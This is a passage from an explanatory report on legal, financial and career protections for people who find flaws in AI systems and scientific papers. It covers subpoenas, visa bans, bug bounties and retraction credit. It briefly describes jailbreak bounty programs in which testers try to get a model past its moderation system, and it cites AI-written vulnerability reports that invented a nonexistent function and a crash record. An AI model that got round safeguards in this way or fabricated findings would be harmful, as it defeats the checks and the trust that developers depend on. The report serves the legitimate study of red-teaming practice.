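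Encode formally refused to provide any documents, and Calvin said in October that OpenAI had not replied. This doesn't show that the student could safely ignore a subpoena. A lawyer can object to overly broad requests and ask a court to narrow them, but deleting messages after receiving a subpoena could be a crime.

### Visa bans and government investigations

In May 2025 the US State Department announced that it would restrict visas for foreigners it held responsible for censoring Americans. A cable that December reportedly told consular officers to look for past work on misinformation, fact-checking, content moderation, and trust and safety, as the US District Court for the District of Columbia recounts in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026). "Trust and safety" is the industry's term for protecting users from abuse and harmful material, so the term could cover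 some people who test chatbots for dangerous answers.

On 23 December the department barred five people from the country:

- Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner;
- Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the nonprofit that X had sued;
- Clare Melford, whose Global Disinformation Index rated news sites by their risk of spreading disinformation;
- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German nonprofit that helps targets of online abuse.

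Ahmed was a permanent resident of the United States, and the government had also declared him deportable. He sued, and a day later a federal judge temporarily barred the authorities from detaining him, according to JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025).

Fortune (2025) reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused "ideologues in Europe" of organized efforts to make American platforms punish views they opposed. *Trump Bars Global Censorship Agents From Entering US* (Mitchell, 2025) presented the administration's argument that conduct could be legal abroad and still harm American interests. This argument is strongest for Breton, who warned Musk in 2024 that X would face penalties under European law if it didn't curb illegal content. It is much weaker for the other four, who could publish research, complain or lobby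 advertisers but could not fine a platform.

The bans also affected people the government hadn't named. Some members of the coalition asked it to remove their names from its website, and foreign members declined to put theirs on its research report. Some who lived in the United States had already skipped its 2025 summit in Berlin because they feared they wouldn't be let back in. The coalition suspended its American events and split its next summit between two countries, which added tens of thousands of dollars in costs.

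The coalition sued in March 2026, and on 14 July Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues. He found that the policy probably violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because it penalized only people on one side of the debate over moderation. In November he clarified, at the coalition's request, that the suspension covered a disputed paragraph, according to the docket published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the coalition. The suspension is temporary, so a foreign student who tests chatbots for hate speech should still talk to an immigration lawyer before traveling. The student in the invented example has less to fear, since a leak of home addresses has little to do with moderation.

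American citizens can face pressure from Congress instead. A House subcommittee subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied disinformation, on the theory that its research was a form of censorship. Private plaintiffs sued on the same theory. The observatory lost its funding and leaders and, according to the court, eventually wound down.

### What anonymity protects

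Anonymity makes retaliation harder. PubPeer lets people comment under pseudonyms it assigns, often the scientific names of species. It also asks them to rely on evidence that readers can check, so a comment about two identical images can be useful whoever wrote it.

This hasn't prevented legal threats or lawsuits. Yandell reported in *PubPeer Threatened with Legal Action* that in 2014 PubPeer's moderators, then anonymous themselves, disabled some discussions and revealed that they had received a legal threat. Later that year Fazlul Sarkar, a cancer researcher who had lost a job offer after anonymous criticism of his papers, sued the commenters and demanded their identities.

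The American Civil Liberties Union represented PubPeer. A Michigan trial judge protected the anonymity of all but one of the commenters in 2015, and an appeals court protected the last commenter's anonymity in 2016. Under Michigan law, anyone seeking to identify an anonymous critic must first try to notify the critic and describe a valid legal claim. This makes it harder to sue just to learn a name, but other states and countries have different rules.

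Critics of PubPeer object that anonymous commenters never have to answer for their accusations, according to Vice's *Anonymous Internet Vigilantes Are Taking Peer Review Into Their Own Hands*. Anonymous reports are also easier to dismiss and harder to follow up. In April 2022 an unnamed person emailed journal editors about an alleged scheme to sell research papers through special issues. Multiple later attempts to reach the sender failed, according to Social Science Space.

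AI finders get less protection from anonymity than sleuths do. A sleuth can download a paper without its author knowing, but a chatbot's developer may record each prompt and the account that sent it. If the student reported the exact prompt under a false name, the name would hide the student from the company's fans, but the company could probably identify the account by searching its records. Leaving out the prompt would make the leak very hard to reproduce.

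The student could instead give their real name to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, and ask it to withhold the name and pass on the engineers' questions. The companies might still work out who sent the report, but they could get answers, and strangers wouldn't have a name to search for. But the student might not get public credit.

### Legal and personal support

Climate scientists have the best-developed source of legal help. The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund, an American nonprofit, gives free, confidential advice to scientists who face harassment or legal intimidation, including those whose interests differ from their employer's. According to its *Legal Services*, it also represents some scientists for free, raises money for their defense and files supporting briefs in court. A student may need independent advice because the university's lawyers work for the university, which might prefer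 to end a dispute by having the student's post taken down.

The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund has helped more than 400 people since 2011, according to its *15 Years of Defending Science* (2026). It helped a record 72 in 2025, nearly three times its average of about 27 a year. The increase could mean that attacks are becoming more common or that more scientists know about the fund. The totals don't show how the cases ended. In Scientific American, the fund and a whistleblower support group wrote that most of the people they had helped during the first Trump administration decided not to go public.

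People who find flaws in AI systems have nothing quite like it, but several organizations offer part of what they need. The National Academies name most of the organizations in the table.

| Problem | Where to ask | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Legal threat over scientific work | Climate Science Legal Defense Fund | Free advice and sometimes a lawyer; other disciplines case by case |
| Legal threat over security testing | Security Research Legal Defense Fund | Help with lawyers' fees |
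| Online or offline harassment | Expert Voices Together | One-to-one crisis support |
| Hacking, or publication of private details | Access Now's Digital Security Helpline | Emergency technical help for people in civil society |
| A campaign aimed at the university | Researcher Support Consortium | Guides and templates for institutions |

A doctoral student could reasonably approach all of these. A hobbyist who tests chatbots has fewer options, because several of the services are meant for academics and the hobbyist has no institution to issue a statement. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research could help people find one another. It has roughly 500 members in 47 countries, and its work also covers the effects of AI.

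Vaccine scientist Peter Hotez and Michael Mann, a climate scientist who helped establish the climate fund, want to extend its model to other fields. In *Support Scientists Who Stand Up* (2025), they write that some employers have abandoned scientists after baseless attacks or threats of violence. A Texas foundation was exploring a biomedical version of the fund with Hotez.

An AI version could start with a few lawyers who understand computer-crime law, someone who can help with online abuse, and a small emergency budget. It should accept people based on how they tested and reported a flaw, so hobbyists could qualify. Developers could contribute money, but they shouldn't choose the cases, because some applicants would need protection from those developers.

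### People who are wrongly accused

Accusations can do lasting harm to innocent people. The biologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari spent a decade under suspicion after Margot O'Toole, a junior researcher, questioned her data in 1986. Federal investigators concluded that Imanishi-Kari had committed misconduct, but an appeals panel rejected all 19 charges in 1996. O'Toole struggled for years to find another job in science. A fair process would have protected O'Toole, who raised her doubts honestly, and spared Imanishi-Kari punishment for unproven charges.

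Online criticism can have consequences even without an official accusation. *Who Watches the Watchers?* (2025) describes a scientist who lost speaking invitations after a campaign of anonymous criticism, although the scientist's institution saw no need for a formal investigation. This is weak evidence, because the scientist is unnamed and a decision not to investigate doesn't prove the critics wrong. But the harm is plausible, because a conference organizer can drop a speaker without hearing their side.

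Protection should therefore depend on the finder's evidence and conduct. Finders who test carefully, show their evidence, invite a reply and correct mistakes promptly should stay protected even if their finding turns out to be wrong. Those who invent results, publish a person's home address or encourage others to harass that person should lose protection, even if their original criticism was right. ScienceGuardians should be judged by the same standard. If the group sends an employer real evidence against a sleuth, the employer should investigate, but it needn't act on insinuations.

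The student's post should name the chatbot and its developer but leave out the engineers who answered the student's emails. An angry reader looking for someone to blame could harass them at home, even though they may have had no say over the training data.

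## Paying people who find flaws

The student has tested three chatbots, sent four reports, waited 90 days and prepared for angry emails, all without pay. A bug bounty might reward some of this work, but companies designed their bounties mainly for ordinary security holes and pay little or nothing for many flaws specific to AI. People who expose faulty research usually earn nothing, although one recently received about $2.6 million under an American fraud law.

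### From scope to payment

A company opens a bounty by publishing the bounty's scope, which lists the products people may test and the flaws the company will pay for. A bounty hunter who finds such a flaw sends in a report, often through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. If the report passes triage and nobody has already reported the flaw, the company pays an amount within the range it set for flaws of that severity.

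Whether a hunter gets paid often depends on small rules. In its security bounty, Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and only if its staff can reproduce it. Several flaws with a single cause earn one bounty. If a report only leads the company to describe a risk in its documentation, Anthropic may choose to pay $100. These rules make sense for the company, which gains little from hearing about the same flaw twice. But they leave most of the risk with hunters, who can't see what others have reported and may spend weeks on a duplicate.

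OpenAI treated bug hunters more generously when it raised its payments in November 2026. It applied the new ranges to reports still awaiting a decision and promised to make up the difference on bounties from the previous 30 days, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. It also pays more for high-quality reports, because a reliable demonstration helps engineers develop a fix.

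### Who earns the money and why they take part

In a 2023 study, Omer Akgul and colleagues asked 56 bounty hunters to list what mattered to them in their work, had 159 rate the importance of each factor, and interviewed 24. Money and the chance to learn were the most important benefits, and reputation was among the least. Hunters chose between programs mainly by their scope. Their most serious complaints were about communication, such as companies that didn't respond or disputed a finding.

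The study covered people who were already hunting for bounties, so it can't show what would attract newcomers. A doctoral student may well care more about credit than these hunters did. Still, the results suggest that a company could attract more hunters by answering them promptly, which costs less than doubling its payments.

Earnings are harder to estimate. *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* (McDade, 2025) reports that Google paid nearly $12 million to 660 researchers in 2024. That averages about $18,000 each, but excludes everyone who searched and found nothing Google would pay for. If there were four such people for every paid researcher, the average would fall to about $3,600.

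The money is also concentrated. HackerOne reported that its programs paid $81 million in the year to mid-2025, with $51 million coming from just 100 programs. In a 2018 study of bounties on HackerOne and at Facebook, Ryan Ellis and colleagues found that a small group of hunters discovered a large share of the flaws. For most hunters, then, bounties are occasional extra income.

### The AI bounties open in late 2026

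OpenAI pays far more for security flaws than for safety flaws. The company raised its top security bounty from $20,000 to $100,000 in *Security on the path to AGI*, published in March 2025. Since November 2026, a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT has earned up to $30,000 before bonuses, with the $100,000 reserved for exceptional cases. The separate safety bounty pays at most $7,500, according to Quinn in the technology news site DIGIT.

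Biological risk is the exception. In July 2026, OpenAI turned a temporary bounty into a permanent private program and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) describes the earlier round, in which a single prompt had to get the model to answer five biosafety questions from a new chat without triggering its moderation system. Only the first person to do this could win the full $25,000.

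Google's AI bounty pays most for flaws in its flagship products, which include Search, the Gemini apps and Workspace. The highest basic reward is $20,000, and bonuses for novelty and report quality can raise it to $30,000, TechRadar reported in *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Bounty hunters must verify their reports and describe a clear risk in plain language, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. By the time this program opened in October 2025, Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products, SecurityWeek reported. By comparison, it paid $12 million for all kinds of flaws in 2024 alone.

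| Program | What it pays for | Top payment | Who may enter | May the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | Security flaws in its products | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | The public | There is a route to publication |
| OpenAI safety | Hijacked AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, ways around account bans | $7,500 | The public | Not addressed in the announcement |
| OpenAI biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Selected applicants | Only as a confidentiality agreement allows |
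| Anthropic security | Flaws in its infrastructure and code | No maximum in the rules | Anyone not under US sanctions | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
| Anthropic model safety | Universal jailbreaks | $25,000 in a 2025 round | Invited applicants | Only as a confidentiality agreement allows |
| Google AI | Attacks on its AI products that cause security problems or serious abuse | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | The public | There is a route to publication |

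Anthropic ran its 2025 bug bounty round by invitation so that it could give participants timely feedback (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). In its security bounty, Anthropic promises never to stop people from reporting similar flaws to other organizations, and every AI company should make the same promise.

### Flaws that earn nothing

None of these programs lists biased answers or harmful advice among the flaws it pays for. Anthropic's security bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Google's AI bounty also excludes problems with content. Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* offered no reward for copyright problems or for harmful answers that people could easily find elsewhere. OpenAI's safety bounty gives rude language as an example of a result it won't pay for.

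The student's leak is a borderline case. OpenAI might pay for it, but Anthropic probably wouldn't under its security bounty, because the leak concerns what a model writes. Google's 2023 criteria covered attacks that recovered sensitive training data word for word, but the company has since rewritten its program, so a finder would need to check the current rules.

If the student had instead found that the chatbots gave worse legal advice to people with foreign-sounding names, payment would have been much less likely. OpenAI's bounty requires a clear remedy, and bias seldom has one. Companies also reasonably worry about cost, since anyone could produce thousands of slightly unfair answers and ask to be paid for each.

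A contest avoids this problem by offering a fixed sum for the best evidence. Twitter ran one in 2021 on its photo-cropping algorithm. The first prize of $3,500 went to Bogdan Kulynych, who showed that the algorithm favored faces that looked slim, young and light-skinned. An AI developer could run a similar contest each year on legal, medical or financial advice and require entrants to show a pattern across many answers.

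### What a finder can expect to gain

A finder's *expected gain* is the average result if many people in the same position made the same attempt. As an invented example, suppose a finder values their time at $50 an hour and needs 60 hours to test a system and write the report. They have a 30% chance of a $5,000 bounty and a 0.5% chance of a legal dispute that costs $200,000.

The finder's time costs $3,000. The expected bounty is 30% of $5,000, or $1,500, and the expected legal loss is 0.5% of $200,000, or $1,000. The finder therefore loses $2,500 on average.

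| Change | Expected bounty | Cost of time | Expected legal loss | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,500 | $3,000 | $1,000 | −$2,500 |
| Remove the legal risk | $1,500 | $3,000 | $0 | −$1,500 |
| Double the bounty | $3,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Do both | $3,000 | $3,000 | $0 | $0 |

Doubling the bounty helps the finder more than removing the legal risk, but it costs the company an average of $1,500 more per attempt. Promising not to sue good-faith researchers costs almost nothing, so the company should do that first. The promise may also be worth more to the finder than the table shows. A student who could never pay $200,000 would probably give up more than $1,000 to avoid a one in 200 chance of owing it.

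The company could also waste less of the finder's time. Suppose half of failed attempts fail because the flaw is out of scope or already reported, and the company would confirm this if the finder asked after five hours. The finder would then save 55 hours in 35% of attempts. That is worth about $960 per attempt on average, nearly as much as removing the legal risk.

The result also depends heavily on how much the finder's time is worth. Someone who would otherwise earn $10 an hour loses only $100 on average under the original terms, and gains $900 without the legal risk. This may help explain why bounties attract people from countries with lower wages, although many of them would find an American lawsuit even harder to fight.

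### Paying people to check research

The closest thing to a bug bounty in science is ERROR, a project based at the University of Bern that began in 2024. It pays specialists up to 1,000 Swiss francs to check an influential psychology paper, and up to 2,500 francs more if they find serious errors. The authors must agree to the check. They receive 250 francs for taking part and another 250 if the checker finds only minor errors or none.

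Paying the authors should make the process less hostile, and paying checkers a basic fee lets them earn money without finding an error. ERROR's main weakness is that authors can refuse. Someone who has invented data has a strong reason to turn down the 250 francs, so ERROR is much better suited to finding honest mistakes than fraud.

Rege's *The case for a bug bounty in ML* proposes paying people who find flaws in 100 influential machine-learning papers. The program wouldn't need the authors' consent, because the papers' code, models and test data are often public. Proof that test questions had leaked into a model's training data might earn $5,000, and exposing a made-up baseline (the result a new method claims to beat) might earn around $50,000. Three senior researchers would judge each claim, and the paper's authors could publish a reply.

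Rege estimates the total cost at $3 million to $5 million, or $30,000 to $50,000 per paper. ERROR set out to check a similar number of papers for about 250,000 francs. Rege's program would cost more because it would have to pay for computing time and much larger bounties. A cheaper trial of ten papers would show whether judges and authors could agree on what counts as an error. Rege worries most that authors would retaliate against checkers. Scientists might also share less of their code and data if sharing made them easier targets.

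People who stand to profit from exposing fraud sometimes pay for such checks already. *Bounty hunters for science* (Said, 2024) describes two well-known cases in Alzheimer's research where the money came from short sellers, investors who profit when a company's share price falls. In one, a lawyer for short sellers paid the neuroscientist Matthew Schrag $18,000 to examine research behind an experimental drug. Short sellers can fund careful work, but only where a listed company has something to lose, and they gain from making a problem look as bad as possible.

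Public money could extend bounties to more of science. *Bounty Hunters for Science* (Said, 2025) proposes that the Office of Research Integrity, which oversees research funded by US health agencies, pay people who expose serious problems. Students and junior researchers who report their own supervisors would receive more, because they risk losing a degree or a recommendation. Said suggests adding at least $1 million to the office's budget of about $15 million. Paying someone to run the program might leave $800,000, enough for 16 bounties of $50,000. This would be a useful trial, but $50,000 is not much compensation for someone who loses a career by reporting a problem.

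### The False Claims Act and the Dana-Farber settlement

The United States already has a law that can pay far more. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue someone who has knowingly cheated the federal government, and the government can then take over the case. The defendant may have to pay three times the government's loss. The person who sued generally receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the government takes over, and 25% to 30% if it doesn't.

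Sholto David, a biologist in Wales, used this law against the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. In January 2024 he wrote a blog post about duplicated and apparently altered images in papers by leading scientists at the institute. He sued that April, arguing in effect that the government had paid for unreliable research. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that Dana-Farber would pay $15 million to settle the claims, which concerned grants from the National Institutes of Health. David's share was 17.5%, or $2,625,000.

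David worked largely from published papers, so an outsider can earn a large reward without secret documents. But sleuthing isn't a reliable way to earn a living. A suit must concern federal money and have evidence that someone knowingly or recklessly made a false claim, and most errors in papers involve no such claim. David's case also took about 20 months, which is quick for this kind of suit.

The legal basis for these rewards has been disputed. In September 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled such suits unconstitutional because they let a private person use the government's power without a proper appointment. Two years later a court upheld whistleblower suits, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026). The Supreme Court could still disagree, since three justices expressed doubts in 2023. Anyone planning a suit should ask a lawyer about the latest rulings in the court where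 they would file.

### Whether the act could reach an AI supplier

The False Claims Act applies to any company that sells to the federal government, so it could apply to an AI developer that does. It has already been used over security flaws in ordinary software. In 2019 Cisco paid $8.6 million to settle claims that it had sold federal and state agencies video surveillance software with security holes it knew about. James Glenn, who had reported the holes in 2008 while working for a Danish partner of Cisco, received more than $1 million. In 2025 Illumina, which makes machines for reading DNA, paid $9.8 million over similar claims.

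The student would need to show more than a flaw. Suppose a federal agency bought one of the three chatbots under a contract that required the company to protect personal data. The company read the student's report, did nothing and kept sending invoices as if it had met the requirement. A lawyer could argue that the company knowingly made false claims for payment. The student would also have to show that the broken promise was important enough to affect the government's decision to pay.

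The student's dated report would be strong evidence of what the company knew, but doctoral students rarely see government contracts. Glenn had worked for a business partner, and a former employee brought the Illumina case. An employee of the AI company or the agency would therefore be better placed to sue.

The reward could also be small. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1, so triple damages would be only $3. The act adds a penalty of more than $14,000 for each false claim, but the reward would still be modest unless there were many invoices. It could be much larger for a military contract worth $100 million.

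A finder considering a suit should see a lawyer before publishing anything, because courts can dismiss a case that relies on facts the news media have already reported, unless the person suing was the original source. The finder must also file the complaint in secret and keep quiet about it for at least 60 days while the government investigates. Judges often extend this period, sometimes for years.

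### Floods of reports

Paying for reports also attracts people who send worthless ones. The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that its security team of seven was getting three or four reports a week in September 2025. He wrote that most of them did not identify a real security problem.

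Some reports written with AI were entirely made up. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes one that placed the flaw in a function that didn't exist and included an invented crash record. curl's team still had to check such reports, and Stenberg described how exhausting it was to tell people many times a day that a flaw wasn't real. On 1 February 2026 curl ended its bounty, which had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In its current policy, curl states that it "never offers rewards for reported vulnerabilities".

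Someone who sends machine-written reports can profit under the same arithmetic that discourages a careful finder. Suppose each report takes six minutes to produce, which costs the sender $5 at $50 an hour, and has a 1% chance of earning $5,000. The sender gains an average of $45 per report. If a reviewer paid at the same rate needs an hour for each report, the company spends an average of $5,000 on reviewing for every valid flaw, in addition to the bounty.

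Later in 2026, the reports curl received that were made with AI became "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy", as Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026), and the team could not ignore real weaknesses just because people had found them with AI. But during one stretch in October, the team received about ten reports a day, roughly 20 times the rate of a year earlier, according to Stenberg in *Daniel's week* (2026). Checking a report can take hours or days. Even at four hours each, ten reports a day would keep five people busy full-time.

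Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had noticed the same change by March. One of them, Willy Tarreau, wrote that the kernel's security team was getting five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier. Most were correct, but different people using similar tools had begun to report the same bugs.

A report can identify a real bug but exaggerate its threat to security. Stenberg found AI tools good at spotting bugs but weak at judging whether they threaten anyone's security. In November, a free Anthropic scanning service that curl had signed up for sent the project a single email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the service rated 44 of the 45 claimed vulnerabilities as low severity and the other as medium. One large batch is hard to handle, but Stenberg thought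 other people would probably have found the same problems and reported them separately.

Google, by contrast, suspended its bounty for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, in October 2026 after a surge of invalid AI-generated reports overwhelmed its reviewers, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. The program had paid up to $31,337 for a flaw. Google has promised an update in early 2027, and its other bounties remain open, according to Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*.

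Ending payment may partly explain why curl's reports improved while those sent to Google, which kept paying, stayed poor. But AI tools also improved during the year, and curl is an unusually well-tested program with a demanding team. Curl's experience does show that ending payment doesn't stop a flood of reports. Once AI makes flaws easy to find, some people will report them for credit, for publicity or simply to help.

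AI developers should expect similar floods of reports about their own models, since anyone can use one model to write thousands of attacks on another. Developers can afford far more reviewers than a volunteer project, but they will also have to run each reported prompt many times to find out how often it works.

### Who loses out from each remedy

Every way of reducing bad reports also keeps out some people who might have sent good ones.

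| Remedy | What it discourages | Whom it keeps out |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit that careful reporters get back | Mass submission | People with little money or no accepted means of payment |
| Reputation score | Repeated bad reports | Newcomers, including experts from other fields |
| Invitation only | Nearly all unrequested reports | People who find a flaw by accident or have no contacts |
| Working demonstration | Invented flaws | People who can't program, or can't show the harm safely |
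| No payment | Reports sent only for money | People who can't afford to work for nothing |
| Limit on open reports per person | Mass submission from one account | Almost nobody, but a cheat can open more accounts |

Deposits discourage bad reports only if they are large enough. In the example of machine-written reports, losing $20 on each bad report would still leave the sender with an average gain of about $25. Losing $50 would leave a small loss. But $50 is several days' pay in some countries, and a finder who fears that the company will wrongly reject the report may not want to risk it. A company that uses deposits should return them for every report made in good faith, even if the finding is wrong.

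Reputation scores are fairer to hunters with little money, though they make it harder for new hunters to take part. HackerOne scores hunters by how often their reports are valid, and a program can refuse people with low scores. The student, who has a single finding, would have no score. OpenAI's new loyalty program pays larger bonuses to people in higher tiers but doesn't shut out beginners.

As a compromise, GitHub split its bug bounty into a public and a private program in July 2026 (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). This works well if the public program still has enough staff, but otherwise the company ends up using it for reports it doesn't intend to read.

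Since 26 October, the curl project has instead asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that more than 90% of recent submissions had fallen below high severity. An AI developer could also invite public reports of biased or foolish answers, which criminals can't easily exploit. It shouldn't invite public reports of flaws like the student's leak, because they would give stalkers the prompt.

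For most AI flaws, the best approach would be to limit how many reports each person can have open and to require evidence. The curl project already allows each contributor only two open proposals for code changes at a time. A newcomer could start with two open reports and earn a higher limit as the company confirmed them. Each report would have to include the details that engineers need to reproduce the flaw. These conditions would stop someone from sending hundreds of untested reports but still let the student take part. Invitations make sense only where the test itself is dangerous, as with biological weapons.

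### Whether money weakens public spirit or buys silence

Some people object that paying for a good deed makes it feel like a commercial transaction, and there is some evidence for this. In a Swedish experiment published in 2008, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson offered people a small payment to become blood donors. Among women, the share who agreed fell from 52% to 30%, but it was 53% when they could give the money to charity. The payment had no clear effect on men.

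But later research on real blood drives mostly found that rewards brought in more donors. Testing an AI system for 60 hours also demands much more than giving blood, and unpaid testing mainly attracts people who are salaried elsewhere. Akgul and colleagues found that money was one of hunters' main reasons for taking part. Said makes a similar reply about science, where researchers already respond to incentives that don't always favor the truth. Offering a choice between cash and a donation would answer much of the objection at little cost, and some bounty programs already do this.

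A more serious danger is that companies will pay people to keep flaws secret. In 2016 two hackers stole data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers and demanded payment. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty and had them sign confidentiality agreements. A jury later convicted the company's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime. The hackers were extortionists rather than good-faith researchers, but the case shows that a company can use a bounty to hide a problem from the people it affects.

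In the round of OpenAI's biology bounty that opened in April 2026, the confidentiality agreement covered every prompt, every finding and all communication with the company. The danger of a leaked prompt justifies keeping the prompts secret, but not hiding how many universal jailbreaks people found or whether the company fixed them. Customers and governments need that information to judge how well the safeguards work, and it would help an attacker very little.

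A fair agreement would therefore separate the payment from the finder's right to speak. Dangerous prompts and answers could stay secret permanently, but the finder could warn regulators and other affected developers at any time, and could publish a general description of the flaw after 90 days. If the company wanted more secrecy, it would have to explain its reasons to an independent expert, and it couldn't withhold the bounty in the meantime.

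The student should read the terms before entering any program, because a confidentiality agreement may cover the finding even if the company refuses to pay for it. A $5,000 bounty would not be worth accepting if its terms prevented the student from describing the leak in their dissertation.

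## Giving finders credit and a career

Public credit could help a doctoral student more than a $5,000 bounty, because the student needs a degree and then a job. But universities seldom reward people for finding other people's mistakes. Software security is better at giving credit, because its public records of flaws can name the people who found them, but many AI flaws don't qualify for such a record.

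### Why finding flaws seldom helps an academic career

Mu Yang is a neuroscientist who runs a laboratory at Columbia University that studies mouse behavior. *Scientific sleuthing* (Grove, 2026) reports that she also spends as much as 30 hours a week looking for manipulated images in published papers. Her reports have led to more than 300 retractions since 2022. Even at 30 hours every week for four years, that is only about 20 hours of work per retraction. She once found versions of the same graph in 72 papers, each supposedly about a different study.

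Universities hire and promote people largely for their papers, citations and grants, and finding flaws in other people's work rarely produces any of them. When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes its own notice, so the sleuth gets nothing that others can cite. Grants are scarce too. In Times Higher Education's *Scientific sleuthing* (2023), Debora Weber-Wulff, a Berlin computer scientist who helps expose plagiarized doctorates, described funding for research on misconduct as "extremely hard" to obtain. One exception is a European Research Council project on why science fails to correct itself, which has €8 million over six years and ends in May 2027.

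Sleuths also make enemies who may later judge their work. Scientists review one another's papers and grant applications anonymously, so a sleuth may never learn that a hostile review came from someone they had criticized. *NSF Fellows’ perceptions about incentives, research misconduct, and scientific integrity* (2023) surveyed people who had held a prestigious US fellowship for graduate students. Fewer than one in three said they would report misconduct, and more than half weren't sure they would do anything. Survey answers don't always predict behavior, but these suggest that many young scientists see little to gain from speaking up. The sleuth Lonni Besançon says in *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) that those who do speak up are often junior.

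Most of the benefit of finding an error goes to people other than the finder, such as patients and the researchers who would have built on a false result. Dorothy Bishop, an emeritus professor of psychology at Oxford, estimated how much journals depend on volunteers in *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles* (2026), a post on her blog, deevybee. She looked at 800 papers that had at least 100 citations and that journals had retracted or withdrawn between 2021 and 2025. Somebody had already criticized 58% of them on PubPeer. The ten most prolific commenters she could identify had made the first comment on 27% of the papers.

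A comment posted before a retraction didn't necessarily cause it, since the journal may already have been investigating. But if ten people were the first to criticize more than a quarter of these papers in public, losing even a few of those critics would do science a lot of harm.

### Naming sleuths in retraction notices

For years most publishers didn't routinely name the people who had alerted them to problems in papers. In 2024 David Allison, dean of a public health school at Indiana University, asked Springer Nature to name his team in the notice for a retraction the team had prompted. An editor replied that the publisher's policy was not to "acknowledge any external parties" (Oransky and Allison, 2025, *Data sleuths' work is thankless. They must get credit for retractions*).

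Frontiers, a publisher with more than 200 journals, began offering credit that same year. If an outsider's complaint leads to a retraction, Frontiers tells that person the outcome and offers to thank them in the notice. Retraction Watch's *Noticed* (2025) reports that one sleuth, a software engineer in Kazakhstan named Alexander Magazinov, appeared under his own name in March 2025. Another, Claire Francis, who works under a pseudonym, chose to appear as "the concerned reader". By July, Springer Nature and Wiley were also working on policies for giving credit.

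In August 2025, the Committee on Publication Ethics issued retraction guidelines under which a journal "could" name the person who raised the concerns, if relevant and with permission, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. The guidelines don't require journals to give credit, but they help editors who want to. Holden Thorp, the editor in chief of *Science*, had earlier told a National Academies committee that universities and authors were often very hostile to naming sleuths, but that his journals would start doing it if they had a guideline to point to.

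Oransky and Allison argue that the published record should show what happened, and that academics work for credit. They suggest that leaving the finder out of a notice is a form of plagiarism. The charge is fair if the notice repeats a sleuth's analysis without citing it, but less fair if the notice only states that the data are unreliable. Naming finders also lets readers see how often a journal's own checks failed.

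Springer Nature worried mainly that people named in a notice could face legal trouble, that the record is permanent, and that it is hard to decide how much help deserves a mention. Credit is also awkward to divide when several people have commented on the same paper. These are good reasons to ask permission and set clear rules, but not to refuse someone who wants to be named. Elsevier journals had already named Elisabeth Bik in dozens of notices.

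A line of thanks may still do little for a finder's career, because the databases that universities use to assess researchers don't count it. Publishers could easily fix this by recording the finder's name and ORCID, a permanent number that identifies a researcher, in the data attached to each notice.

### A name published without permission

In August 2025 the journal *BMC Nephrology* published a paper on chronic kidney disease in people with lupus. That November the researcher Fatima Zahra told the editors that the authors had not excluded people under 25 from their data, although they claimed in their methods section that they had. The journal later published a correction that included an email in which the authors named her, though nobody had asked her permission.

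Zahra called this "ethical editorial malpractice", according to Retraction Watch's *A journal named a sleuth in a correction* (2026). The publisher called it an "administrative error". The journal removed the email from the notice after Retraction Watch asked about it, but by then anyone could have read or copied it.

Other journals have made similar mistakes. In a comment on the Retraction Watch article about credit, a scientist reported that four retraction notices had named them without permission. One listed them as an author of the retraction, so it now appears among their publications.

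The finder should choose whether to appear in a notice and under what name. A journal or company should ask in writing before it publishes, and treat silence as a refusal. It should also ask before telling the criticized authors who complained. In the case of the kidney paper, they could name Zahra only because they knew who she was.

Finders who choose to stay anonymous should be able to claim credit later. A doctoral student, for example, may want to wait until they have a secure job. If a coordinator keeps a dated record of who sent the report, it can confirm the student's claim years later or vouch for it privately to an employer.

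### How software finders get credit

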